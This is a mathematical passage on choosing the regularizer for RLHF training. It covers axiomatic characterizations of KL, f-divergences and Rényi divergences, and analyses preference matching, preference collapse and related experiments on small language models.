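where p is the policy, s is the reference, and δ is some function of two probabilities. Every f-divergence has sum form, and so does squared Euclidean distance. The exponential of KL, minus 1, lacks it when there are three or more outcomes, although it inherits data processing from KL because the exponential is an increasing function.

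Additivity requires the divergence for two independent answers to equal the sum of the divergences for each answer. Suppose a model answers two prompts independently, with the probabilities of the example each time. The KL divergence over the nine possible pairs of answers is 0.222, twice the value for one prompt. The chi-squared divergence Σ p_i²/s_i − 1 more than doubles, from 0.214 for one prompt to 0.473 for two. Additivity is the special case of the chain rule in which the second stage is the same in every branch. It does not imply the full chain rule, so it permits divergences that Leinster's theorem excludes.

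### Sum form with data processing

With three or more outcomes, a divergence that has sum form and obeys data processing must be an f-divergence. Pardo and Vajda published this, the main result about sum form, in 1997. According to Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, the 1997 proof does not work for two outcomes, a limit that later authors overlooked.

The core of the argument is short and uses only sufficiency. Take two outcomes with probabilities x and y under the reference and tx and ty under the policy. Both have the ratio t, so merging them must leave the divergence unchanged. The terms for all other outcomes cancel, and what remains is

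δ(tx, x) + δ(ty, y) = δ(t(x + y), x + y) + δ(0, 0).

For fixed t, the function δ(tx, x) − δ(0, 0) is therefore additive in x, so it again satisfies Cauchy's equation. If the function is measurable, it equals x times a number that depends only on t. If we write f(t) for that number, the sum becomes Σ s_i f(p_i/s_i), up to a constant that f can absorb.

Sufficiency alone does not make f convex. If f(t) is the smaller of |t − 1| and 1, the sum is never negative and has both sum form and sufficiency, but it is not an f-divergence because f is not convex. Data processing does require f to be convex. Merging two outcomes with different ratios replaces the weighted average of f at those ratios with the value of f at their weighted average, and the total never rises under such merges exactly when f is convex.

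Every divergence in the first section's table passes these tests, so sum form and data processing cannot choose among them. For small departures from the reference, the choice hardly matters. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, notes that f-divergences behave locally like chi-squared, up to a factor that depends on f. For a smooth generator,

D_f(p‖s) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ (p_i − s_i)²/s_i.

For KL, f″(1) = 1, and in the example the approximation gives 0.107 instead of 0.111. Two smooth generators with the same f″(1) therefore give similar policies when β is large. As β shrinks, the policies move further from the reference policy and differ more from each other.

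### Adding the Bregman form

Many Bregman divergences, including squared Euclidean distance, do not satisfy sufficiency. Jiao and colleagues prove, without assuming sum form, that for three or more outcomes the only Bregman divergences that satisfy it are non-negative multiples of KL. Other researchers made a similar claim in 2007 but gave no proof.

With three outcomes, the proof starts from the convex function F that generates the divergence. Merging outcomes 1 and 2 when they have the same ratio must cost nothing, and this forces F, up to linear terms, into the shape

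F(p) = E(p₁ + p₂) + (p₁ + p₂) U(p₁/(p₁ + p₂))

for some functions E and U. One term describes the choice between the pair and outcome 3, and the other describes the choice within the pair, weighted by the probability of getting that far. This is a general version of Shannon's chain rule, although nobody assumed it. Sufficiency also allows us to renumber the outcomes, so the same shape must hold with outcomes 1 and 3 exchanged. Equating the two expressions gives a functional equation whose measurable solutions are multiples of the entropy of a two-way choice, plus linear terms. F must then be a multiple of negative entropy, and its Bregman divergence is KL.

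With a Bregman penalty, the reference enters only as a shift in the rewards. A developer who wants such a penalty, and also wants its value not to depend on uninformative detail, therefore has to use KL.

For three or more outcomes, this theorem also implies that KL is the only divergence that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, because every f-divergence has sufficiency. Jiao and colleagues extend the second result to two outcomes with a separate proof. Write F(p) for the generating function at (p, 1 − p), and set the two formulas equal:

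F(p) − F(s) − F′(s)(p − s) = s f(p/s) + (1 − s) f((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

Differentiating in p gives

F′(p) − F′(s) = f′(p/s) − f′((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

Now put p = xs and let s approach zero. The last term tends to f′(1), so F′(xs) − F′(s) tends to f′(x) − f′(1). We can also go from s to xys in two steps, by way of ys, and add the changes in F′. This gives

f′(xy) − f′(1) = [f′(x) − f′(1)] + [f′(y) − f′(1)].

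Since f′ is increasing, f′(x) − f′(1) must be a multiple of log x. Integrating gives f(t) as a multiple of t log t plus a multiple of t − 1, which generates KL. The published proof derives the same equation by dividing the path into many equal steps, without assuming that f is differentiable.

### Data processing with additivity

If we give up sum form and the Bregman form and ask for additivity instead, a different family appears. The Rényi divergence of order α is

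R_α(p‖s) = log(Σ p_i^α s_i^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

with the values at 1 and ∞ defined as limits. For independent pairs the sum inside the logarithm multiplies, so the divergences add. The table gives some values for the KL policy in the example.

| Order | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −2 log Σ √(p_i s_i) | 0.058 |
| 1 | KL divergence | 0.111 |
| 2 | log Σ p_i²/s_i | 0.194 |
| ∞ | log of the largest ratio p_i/s_i | 0.380 |

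Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) say in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the Rényi divergence satisfies almost the same axioms as KL. Unlike KL, it does not generally satisfy the chain rule. For the entropy-bonus policy, R_2 from the reference is 0.428, while the chain rule would give 0.423.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, prove that mixtures of Rényi divergences are all that remains. Suppose D is additive, obeys data processing, is zero for identical distributions, and is finite whenever the ratios p_i/s_i lie between two positive bounds. Then for every pair with bounded ratios,

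D(p‖s) = ∫ R_α(p‖s) dm₀(α) + ∫ R_α(s‖p) dm₁(α),

where m₀ and m₁ are finite measures on the orders from 1/2 to ∞. Orders below 1/2 add nothing new, because R_α(p‖s) equals α/(1 − α) times R_(1−α)(s‖p). Rényi's own characterization of 1961 assumed more about the form of D.

The proof treats a pair of distributions as a test for deciding which of two hypotheses is true. In David Blackwell's order, one test dominates another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results. Many pairs of tests that are not comparable when used once become comparable when repeated. In Azrieli's example, test A reveals the truth half the time and otherwise gives no information, while test B always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time. Someone who initially considers both hypotheses equally likely will guess wrong 25% of the time after using A once and 10% after using B once. After ten uses,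 the error rates are about 0.05% with A and 0.09% with B. For a single use, the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is already higher for A, at 1.39 against 1.02. Mu and colleagues show that, for the whole family of tests Azrieli considered, this comparison determines whether A dominates B after enough repetitions.

In general one has to compare all orders, in both directions. Apart from borderline cases, a test with higher Rényi divergences throughout will dominate the other once both have been repeated often enough. Additivity carries this back to a single use. If n uses of A dominate n uses of B, data processing gives

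n D(A) = D(A repeated n times) ≥ D(B repeated n times) = n D(B).

D therefore depends on a test only through its Rényi divergences, and it never decreases when they all rise. By a standard argument from functional analysis, an additive, increasing function of this kind can be written as an integral of the Rényi divergences with positive weights.

Sason gives the formula R_α = log(1 + (α − 1)H_α)/(α − 1), where H_α is the f-divergence with generator (t^α − 1)/(α − 1). Differentiating it shows that a policy that is optimal with R_α as the training penalty is also optimal with H_α, with a coefficient that depends on the policy. In the example, a penalty of order 2 with β = 0.625 gives (0.25, 0.45, 0.30), the same policy as the chi-squared divergence Σ p_i²/s_i − 1 with β = 0.5. With a penalty of order ∞, the policy in the example stays at the reference as long as β is above about 0.721, and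 below that value it jumps to giving response 1 zero probability. Data processing and additivity do not make a penalty convex in the policy, so they do not rule out such jumps.

### Where the logarithm comes from

*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) isolates the step that produces the logarithm. Suppose D depends on the two distributions only through H = Σ p_i^α s_i^(1−α), where the order α is fixed between 0 and 1, so that D = φ(H). H lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the distributions agree. If outcomes are replaced at random with increasing probability, H rises continuously to 1, so under the data processing requirement φ cannot increase with H.

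Repeating the comparison n times changes the divergence to nD, by additivity, and H to H^n, so φ(h^n) = nφ(h). Writing h = exp(−u) and ψ(u) = φ(exp(−u)) gives ψ(nu) = nψ(u). Data processing ensures that ψ never decreases, which is the regularity condition needed to prove ψ linear by the same argument as for Cauchy's equation. Hence φ(h) = −c log h for some c ≥ 0.

### Other rules for independent pairs

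Additivity is only one way to combine independent comparisons. If two pairs have chi-squared divergences d₁ and d₂, the combined value is d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂. Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, therefore leave the rule open. In their definition, an f-divergence tensorizes if some function τ satisfies

D_f(p₁ × p₂‖s₁ × s₂) = τ(D_f(p₁‖s₁), D_f(p₂‖s₂))

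whenever both divergences on the right are finite. Here p₁ × p₂ is the joint distribution of independent draws from p₁ and p₂.

The first step is to prove that τ(d₁, d₂) = d₁ + d₂ + γd₁d₂ for some number γ. An f-divergence is an average of f(t) under the reference, so if a coin toss decides which of two comparisons to make, the result is the average of the two divergences. The graph of τ is therefore a straight line in each argument when the other is fixed. Comparing a distribution with itself adds nothing, so τ(0, d) = τ(d, 0) = d. Only the stated form satisfies both conditions.

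The complete theorem also uses a number ℓ, the local characteristic. Take the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities for a reward gap of r, swap the two responses, and let g(r) be the divergence between the original and swapped distributions. Then ℓ is the limit of g(r)/r² as r approaches zero. For KL it is ½. If D_f tensorizes, ℓ is finite, and for some real number E one of the following holds:

- If ℓ = 0, then f(t) = E(t − 1), and the divergence is always zero.
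- If ℓ > 0 and γ = 0, then f(t) = A t log t − B log t + E(t − 1), with A, B ≥ 0 and A + B = 2ℓ.
- If ℓ > 0 and γ ≠ 0, then f(t) = (t^α − 1)/γ + E(t − 1), where α(α − 1) = 2γℓ.

The case γ = 0 is additivity, so an additive f-divergence must be a positive combination of KL and forward KL. For smooth generators, we can check this by combining an arbitrary pair of distributions, with ratio t, with an independent pair whose ratio is 1 + εX, where ε is small and X has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The second pair's divergence is about ½ε²f″(1). The combined divergence exceeds the first pair's by about ½ε² times the average of t²f″(t) under the reference. Additivity requires this increase to equal the second pair's divergence, so t²f″(t) must average f″(1) whenever t has mean 1. Only linear functions of t have this property, so t²f″(t) = At + B. Dividing by t² and integrating twice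 gives the formula in the theorem. Convexity at very large t requires A ≥ 0, and convexity near t = 0 requires B ≥ 0.

Of the six divergences in the first section's table, only KL, forward KL and chi-squared tensorize. Total variation fails because g(r) shrinks in proportion to r rather than r², so its local characteristic would be infinite. KL plus chi-squared fails even though each part tensorizes, because its value for two prompts depends on the two parts separately and not just on their sum.

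When γ ≠ 0, the rule makes 1 + γd multiply across independent pairs, so the rescaled divergence log(1 + γd)/γ is additive. For H_α, where γ = α − 1, this rescaling gives the Rényi divergence of order α, as in Sason's formula.

### Comparing more than two distributions

A penalty that keeps a policy close to two reference models at once would have to compare three distributions. For any number of distributions, data processing and additivity again leave only positive mixtures of certain building blocks. The typical block is

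−log Σ_i p_{1,i}^{α₁} p_{2,i}^{α₂} ⋯ p_{W,i}^{α_W}, with α₁ + ⋯ + α_W = 1,

rescaled to be non-negative. The exponents either all lie between 0 and 1, or one of them exceeds 1 while the others are zero or negative. Limits of such blocks supply the rest: the KL divergences between pairs of distributions, and worst-case terms that resemble the Rényi divergence of order ∞.

Haapasalo (2025), in *Barycentric Decompositions for Extensive Monotone Divergences*, first proved this for finite sets of outcomes, as part of a theory that also covers quantum states. The theorem of Mu and colleagues is the two-distribution case of this result. Haapasalo (2026) extended it to continuous outcomes. Balsubramani found a proof independently, although one lemma uses an argument of Haapasalo's, and credits Haapasalo with priority. Balsubramani also shows that every kind of block is needed and that the weights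 in the mixture are unique once the scale of the exponents in the worst-case terms is fixed. For finite sets of outcomes and rational exponents between 0 and 1, Balsubramani interprets each block as a decay rate. If independent samples are drawn from each distribution, with sizes proportional to the exponents, the probability that all the samples have exactly the same frequencies shrinks exponentially as they grow, and the block is the rate.

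The assumption of bounded ratios is necessary. Balsubramani constructs a quantity that obeys data processing and additivity and is zero for all pairs of distributions with bounded ratios, but is positive for two normal distributions with different means and the same variance. No mixture of the blocks has both of these properties. The assumption is mild for language models. It holds if responses have a maximum length and both models give every token a positive probability, because there are then finitely many possible responses.

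### The exception for two outcomes

Pardo and Vajda's theorem needs at least three outcomes because its proof relies on sufficiency, which places almost no constraint on a divergence when there are only two. If both outcomes have the same ratio p_i/s_i, that ratio must be 1 and the distributions are identical. If the distributions differ, merging the outcomes would lose information, so sufficiency only requires the divergence to stay the same when the two outcomes swap labels. Requiring the divergence to be a sum over outcomes adds no further constraint, because any divergence with this symmetry can be written as a sum of two terms, each equal to half of it.

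Jiao and colleagues give a simple counterexample. For the distributions (p, 1 − p) and (s, 1 − s), let

D = 4(p − s)² = 2(p − s)² + 2((1 − p) − (1 − s))².

With two outcomes, D = 2Σ(p_i − s_i)², which has sum form. D also equals (Σ|p_i − s_i|)², and it obeys data processing because Σ|p_i − s_i| is an f-divergence. But D itself cannot be an f-divergence, because it is a Bregman divergence and not a multiple of KL. With three outcomes, the two expressions for D are no longer equal, and neither has both properties. (Σ|p_i − s_i|)² still obeys data processing but does not have sum form, while 2Σ(p_i − s_i)² has sum form but violates data processing.

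| Requirements | Three or more outcomes | Two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum form and data processing | f-divergences | Also increasing functions of f-divergences, among others |
| Bregman form and sufficiency | KL | Any Bregman divergence whose F is symmetric |
| Form Σ p_i (h(s_i) − h(p_i)), never negative | KL | Many others, such as ½(p − s)² |
| Bregman form and f-divergence | KL | KL |

The third row is based on a theorem Fischer proved in 1972. If the penalty when an outcome occurs is h applied to its predicted probability, the row's formula gives the extra expected penalty for predicting s when the truth is p. With three or more outcomes, only a logarithmic h guarantees that this extra penalty is never negative. With two outcomes, many other functions also guarantee this, and Jiao and colleagues show that a large family remains even after adding the data-processing requirement.

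The results that rely on additivity have no such exception. Two independent two-way choices have four possible outcomes, so additivity itself involves larger sets. Cruz and colleagues note that their theorem needs only a collection of outcome spaces that contains the product of any two of its members.

Each preference pair records a choice between two outcomes. If a developer measures how far predicted choice frequencies are from observed ones, one pair at a time, squared error and KL both obey data processing and have both the sum form and the Bregman form, so these properties don't determine which to use. The regularizer, however, compares distributions over all possible responses, so the theorems for three or more outcomes apply to it even when all the training data are pairs. The developer then needs a reason to require sufficiency or data processing on the whole distribution, and agreement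 on pairs doesn't provide one.

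## Which regularizer makes a policy match human preference shares?

Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer to another. A model that represented them in proportion would give the first answer 70% of the time. Preference matching extends this idea to any number of responses. It requires the policy to equal the choice probabilities of the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger sets:

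π_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j).

The right side is the softmax of the rewards. Unlike data processing and additivity, preference matching specifies the optimal policy for every reward, so it determines the regularizer completely, including its coefficient.

According to Penn DBEI, a University of Pennsylvania department, Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su and Qi Long developed a training method based on this requirement and published it in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Xiao and co-authors first derived the regularizer in 2024, assuming that it is a sum with one term per response. An argument from convex analysis gives the same regularizer without that assumption.

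### Recovering a regularizer from its policies

Set β = 1 for now, and let V(r) be the highest score that any policy can reach when the rewards are r:

V(r) = max over π of [Σ π_i r_i − Ω(π)].

V is the convex conjugate of Ω. If the reward of response i rises by a small amount ε, keeping the optimal policy π unchanged gains π_i ε, so V rises by at least that much. The optimal policy is therefore a subgradient of V, and if only one policy is optimal, it is the gradient. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (Lin, Yin and Liu, 2026) states this for regularizers that are strictly convex and closed (the penalty never jumps upward at the limit of a sequence of policies). The paper models human choices, such as how travelers pick a mode of transport, and treats the penalty as part of the chooser's utility.

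Two regularizers that lead to the same policy for every reward have conjugates with the same gradient, so the conjugates differ by a constant. For a closed convex regularizer, the conjugate determines Ω in turn:

Ω(π) = sup over r of [Σ π_i r_i − V(r)].

The regularizers therefore also differ by a constant. Unlike the earlier argument from first-order conditions, this one does not require Ω to be differentiable, and it also covers policies that assign zero probability to some outputs.

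If the optimal policy is always the softmax, V must have the slopes exp(r_i)/Σ exp(r_j). The function with these slopes is log Σ exp(r_j), known as log-sum-exp, plus a constant that we can ignore. To recover Ω, write s for the softmax of r. Then r_i − V(r) = log s_i, and the expression in brackets becomes

Σ π_i log s_i = −H(π) − KL(π‖s).

Its supremum over all rewards is −H(π), because s can come as close to π as we like. The regularizer is negative entropy.

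The entropy bonus must have a coefficient of 1 because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of rewards. With coefficient β, the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(r_i/β), so β = 0.5 would turn a 70:30 preference into about 84:16.

Ω does not need to be convex for this result. Let Ω be any penalty for which the softmax is optimal at every reward. V is still convex, because it is a maximum of functions linear in r, and its slope is still the softmax, so V equals log-sum-exp plus a constant. Every policy without zeros is the softmax of the rewards r_i = log π_i, for which log-sum-exp is zero. At these rewards the optimal score is Σ π_i log π_i − Ω(π), so Ω(π) must equal −H(π), up to the same constant for all policies. The penalty can differ from this value only for policies with a zero, where it can be larger but not smaller.

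Other ways of turning rewards into probabilities have their own regularizers. Lin and colleagues compare the softmax with two alternatives, which use a number λ to make the probabilities sum to one.

| Optimal policy | Regularizer | Probability of the worse of two responses at a reward gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Negative entropy | 0.005% |
| Sparsemax: r_i − λ, or 0 if that is negative | Half the sum of squares | 0 |
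| Cauchy: ½ + arctan(r_i − λ)/180° | One term per response, with slope tan(180°(π_i − ½)) | 6.3% |

### The preference matching equation

Xiao's team took a different route. They let each response contribute a term R(π_i) that depends only on its own probability, and maximized

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)).

In the notation used so far, Ω(π) = −Σ π_i R(π_i). They also assumed that the policy can be any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. To look for every R that produces matching, form the Lagrangian

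L = Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)) + λ(Σ π_i − 1)

and set its derivative in π_i to zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

If the optimal policy is the softmax, then r_i = log π_i + log Z, where Z = Σ exp(r_j). Substituting gives

R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + log π_i = −λ − log Z.

The right side is the same for every response. Xiao's team treated it as a constant, treated π_i as a variable, and differentiated once more. The result is the preference matching equation:

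πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice gives πR = −π log π + C₁π + C₂, and therefore

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two extra terms, C₁ and C₂/π, only add a constant to the objective, even though C₂/π grows without limit as a response becomes rare. The objective multiplies each term by π_i before adding, so with k responses the C₁ terms sum to C₁ and the C₂/π terms sum to kC₂, whatever the policy. The expected value of −log π is the entropy, so every solution gives the same objective up to a constant.

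First-order conditions alone do not show that the softmax is a maximum, so Xiao's team took the identity that proved the KL policy optimal in the first section and replaced π_opt with the softmax.

### Why two responses are not enough

One step in this derivation needs more care. The right side, −λ − log Z, is the same for every response to a given prompt, but it could change when the rewards change. Define

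F(p) = R(p) + pR′(p) + log p.

The first-order condition requires only that F take the same value at every probability in a given policy. With two responses, this means F(p) = F(1 − p), which many non-constant functions satisfy.

For example, take F(p) = p(1 − p). Integrating gives R(p) = −log p + p/2 − p²/3, plus the usual C₁ and C₂ terms, and this R does not solve the preference matching equation. Yet it matches preferences between two responses perfectly, because the added part of the objective is

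(p²/2 − p³/3) + ((1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3) = 1/6

for every p. The per-response term R is not unique here, but the objective is, as the conjugacy argument guarantees.

A third response removes the ambiguity. If p + q < 1, some policy contains both p and q, with the remaining probability on the third response, so F(p) = F(q). If p + q ≥ 1, we can choose s small enough that one policy contains p and s and another contains q and s, so F(p) = F(s) = F(q). F is therefore constant, and a single integration gives R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π without using a second derivative of R. The example F(p) = p(1 − p) now fails because the policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would require F(0.1) = F(0.8), but F(0.1) = 0.09 and F(0.8) = 0.16.

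### Regularizers that treat responses differently

A KL penalty does not fit the form R(π_i), because the term for each response also depends on its reference probability. Xiao's team therefore allowed a separate function R_i for every response. Matching now requires R_i(π_i) + π_i R_i′(π_i) + log π_i to be equal across responses. With three or more responses, we can hold π₁ fixed and move probability between responses 2 and 3. The value for response 1 does not change, so the value for response 2 cannot change either. Each of these expressions is therefore constant, and the solutions are

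R_i(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂,ᵢ/π.

The last coefficient can differ between responses because it still adds only a constant to the objective. C₁ must be the same for every response, because varying it would amount to changing the rewards.

The KL penalty has R_i(π) = −β log π + β log ref_i. This fits the formula only if β = 1 and every response has the same reference probability. In that case, as the first section showed, the penalty is an entropy bonus plus a constant.

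Changing the divergence does not help. If every response has the same reward, matching preferences requires a uniform policy, but any penalty minimized only at the reference makes the reference optimal. So no f-divergence with a strictly convex generator, strictly convex Bregman divergence or Rényi divergence of positive order can match preferences for all rewards unless the reference is uniform. Xiao's team reached the same conclusion for f-divergences, but they used a formula with the normalizer outside h, which is valid only for KL, as shown in the first section.

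Matching preference shares for one particular reward is a weaker requirement than matching them for every reward, and a KL penalty can sometimes meet it. If people are split 70:30 and β = 2, a reference policy of about 60:40 produces a tuned policy of exactly 70:30. A developer would have to know the shares in advance to choose such a reference.

### Other models of human choice

The exponential in the Plackett–Luce model is itself an assumption about people. Xiao's team also considered models with choice probabilities

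g(r_i) / Σ g(r_j)

for some other positive, increasing function g. They stated a theorem that gives the matching regularizer for any such g:

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + C₁ + (G(g⁻¹(π)) + C₂)/π,

where G is an integral of g. For g(r) = exp(r), this reduces to the earlier solution. For other functions, the theorem is false as stated. Its proof infers from π_i = g(r_i)/Σ g(r_j) that r_i equals g⁻¹(π_i) plus a constant shared by all responses. In fact r_i = g⁻¹(π_i Σ g(r_j)), and the sum comes out of the inverse as a shared constant only when g is exponential.

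Suppose g(r) = r and two responses have rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. The choice model predicts shares of 25:75. The formula gives R(π) = −π/2, so the regularizer penalizes half the sum of the squared probabilities, and the optimal policy is 30:70. The two differ because the policy subtracts a constant λ from each reward before applying g, so that the probabilities g(r_i − λ) sum to 1, while the choice model applies g to each reward and then divides by the total.

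No other regularizer would fix this unless it depended on the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward only adds a constant to the objective, so the optimal policy stays the same. Plackett–Luce probabilities also stay the same, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* proves, but those of the general model change. In the example, adding 0.2 to both rewards changes the predicted shares from 25:75 to 33:67 without changing the optimal policy. If the shares never changed, g(x + c)/g(x) would depend only on c. This is Cauchy's equation again, and since g is increasing, g would have to be exponential.

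We can still match the shares easily by changing the reward. With the reward log g(r_i), the general model becomes the Plackett–Luce model, and the entropy bonus with β = 1 matches it.

Whether the policy matches preference shares also depends on how developers fit the reward. Lin and colleagues fit rewards to observed choices by minimizing the average of V(r) − r_chosen, where r_chosen is the reward of the option a person picked. The derivative of this loss with respect to r_i is the policy's probability of response i minus the share of people who chose it, so the two are equal at the minimum for any strictly convex regularizer that can produce those shares. With the entropy bonus and β = 1, the loss is the negative log-probability of the choices under the Plackett–Luce model, so the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

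With another regularizer, the fitted rewards mean something different. Suppose people choose between two responses 70:30, the reference policy's split is 90:10, and the KL penalty has β = 1. The fitted reward of the popular response is then 1.35 lower than that of the other, which corrects the reference's excessive preference for the popular response and produces a 70:30 policy. Matching therefore singles out entropy because it takes its rewards from the Plackett–Luce model and fits them independently of the regularizer.

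*Mind the Gap* (2026) also starts from the regularizer and uses it to derive a score for each response. It assumes that people's preferences follow a model defined by those scores. Under that assumption, learning to rank responses by score leads to the same policy as regularized RLHF.

Evidence from other kinds of choice suggests that Plackett–Luce is only an approximation. Lin and colleagues learned both the penalty and the rewards from Swissmetro, a dataset of travel choices. Their models predicted held-out choices slightly but significantly better than the standard logit model, which uses the softmax.

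### How far a KL penalty misses

With two responses and a KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds are the reference odds times the 1/β power of the preference odds. The following table shows how often the optimal policy produces response 1 when 70% of people prefer it.

| Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.998% |
| 50:50 | 70.0% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
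| 10:90 | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |

In the first row, no β gives 70%, because the reference already favors response 1 too much and the reward pushes the policy further in that direction. A reference that matched people exactly would not help either. The preference would affect the policy twice, through the reference and through the reward, so a 70:30 reference with β = 1 would give 84:16.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, an 80:20 preference becomes 99.9999:0.0001. These figures assume that the learned rewards are in Bradley–Terry units.

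Xiao's team call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". A small β is one cause, and a reference model that strongly favors one response over another is another. When they sampled pairs of responses to the test prompts, the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspected that differences in length were responsible. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if each is about one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. At β = 1, a 70:30 preference changes the odds by a factor of only 2.3, far too little to offset that.

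The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem, with the policy favoring the response that most people reject until β falls below about 0.39. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that RLHF and direct training on preference pairs are equivalent only if this doesn't happen, and say that the condition often fails in practice.

### Experiments with small language models

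Xiao's team tested preference matching on two open models, OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama-2-7B (2023). They trained reward models on a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used another 12,500 examples for testing.

The plain entropy bonus failed on the smaller model. The model's perplexity, which is the effective number of equally likely tokens it chooses among, was 2,343, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty, but some of the text produced with the entropy bonus was still poor. When asked why birds fly south for the winter, the model praised the northern climate and then repeated the sentence word for word.

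The researchers called this a numerical issue and suggested that the enormous number of possible responses might cause it. A rough calculation suggests that the problem is the target itself. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. Suppose responses are 100 tokens long and about 20 tokens would make sense at each position. Nonsensical responses then outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about e^783. If all sensible responses had the same reward, and all nonsensical ones had the same lower reward, the gap would have to be about 783 for the matching policy to produce sensible text half the time. Raters would have to prefer sense to nonsense at odds of about e^783 to one, and no dataset of human comparisons could establish a preference that strong. If responses could be any length and rewards had a lower bound, the sum of exp(r_j) would be infinite and no matching policy would exist. Duplicate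 responses cause a similar problem because each copy gets its own share of the probability.

Their solution, conditional preference matching, reintroduces the reference policy for unlikely responses. The regularization term is −log π for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and −log(π/ref), as under a KL penalty with β = 1, for the rest. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r_i) above the threshold and to ref_i exp(r_i) below it. For any threshold, the relative probabilities of the responses above it therefore match preferences.

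To measure success, the researchers generated two responses to each test prompt and compared the relative probabilities that the trained model and the reward model assigned to them. The matching divergence in the table is the KL divergence between these two-way distributions, averaged over prompts. Each pair of rows shows the setting with the largest relative improvement for that model.

| Model | Objective | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
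|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |

The researchers tried three thresholds and three values of β on each model. All eighteen conditional runs had a lower matching divergence than the KL run with the same β, by 7% to 41%, but also had higher perplexity.

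It is less clear what the models were matching, because the experiments divide the learned reward by β and treat the result as the reward to match. At β = 0.1, a pair that the reward model scores at 70:30 has a target of 99.98% to 0.02%, which is far from the original split. Xiao's team argue that learned rewards are often inaccurate and that β can recalibrate them. But they tried only 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which enlarge reward gaps or leave them unchanged, so this could only correct a reward model that understates how strong people's preferences are.

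At most three responses to a prompt can have a reference probability of 0.3 or more, because probabilities sum to one, and a response of a hundred tokens will almost never reach that threshold. The conditional objective would therefore be nearly identical to the KL objective if the threshold applied to whole responses. The large differences in the table suggest that the code applied it to individual tokens. The optimal policy would then weight each response by exp(r_i) times the product of the reference probabilities of its unlikely tokens, those below 0.3. Likely tokens would no longer reduce a response's weight, which could explain why average length more than doubled. The policy would match preferences between two responses only if this product were the same for both.

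### When is matching desirable?

Xiao's team wanted matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. Slocum and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are divided among three other options. A model that chose the minimum wage 99% of the time would misrepresent the public. Slocum and colleagues also point out that many preferences are weak. People who hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses will split about evenly, but a policy trained with a small β may use the same word nearly every time.

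Variety can also help with hard problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, but only the less popular technique works. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy tries the second technique 1.7% of the time, so ten attempts have a 16% chance of including it. A policy that matches the preference shares tries it 40% of the time, which raises that chance to over 99%.

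Matching looks worse for a user who asks once. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always gives A pleases a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A matching model gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so it pleases that person with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Always giving the most popular answer maximizes expected approval, so the case for matching has to rest on fair representation or on the value of repeated attempts.

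The case for matching preference shares is even weaker when raters disagree because of mistakes. If each rater has a 20% chance of picking the wrong answer to a factual question, a matching policy is wrong 20% of the time, while a policy trained with a small β acts like a majority vote and almost eliminates the error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their training dataset, which is from the same family as the one Xiao's team used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Bradley–Terry rewards don't show whether the population is divided or the raters were careless, because both produce the same shares.

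Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients. It maximizes

Σ π_i r_i + α H(π) + β Σ π_i log ref_i,

which makes the optimal policy proportional to ref_i^(β/α) exp(r_i/α). Setting α = β recovers the KL penalty. At α = 1 the preference odds are no longer exaggerated, but the policy matches them exactly only if β = 0 or the reference is uniform. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 70:30 preference and 90:10 reference lead to about 74:26, much closer than the 95:5 that KL gives at β = 1. Unlike the plain entropy bonus, this objective still gives nonsensical text a lower weight, though with β/α = 0.1 the reference has much less influence than under KL.

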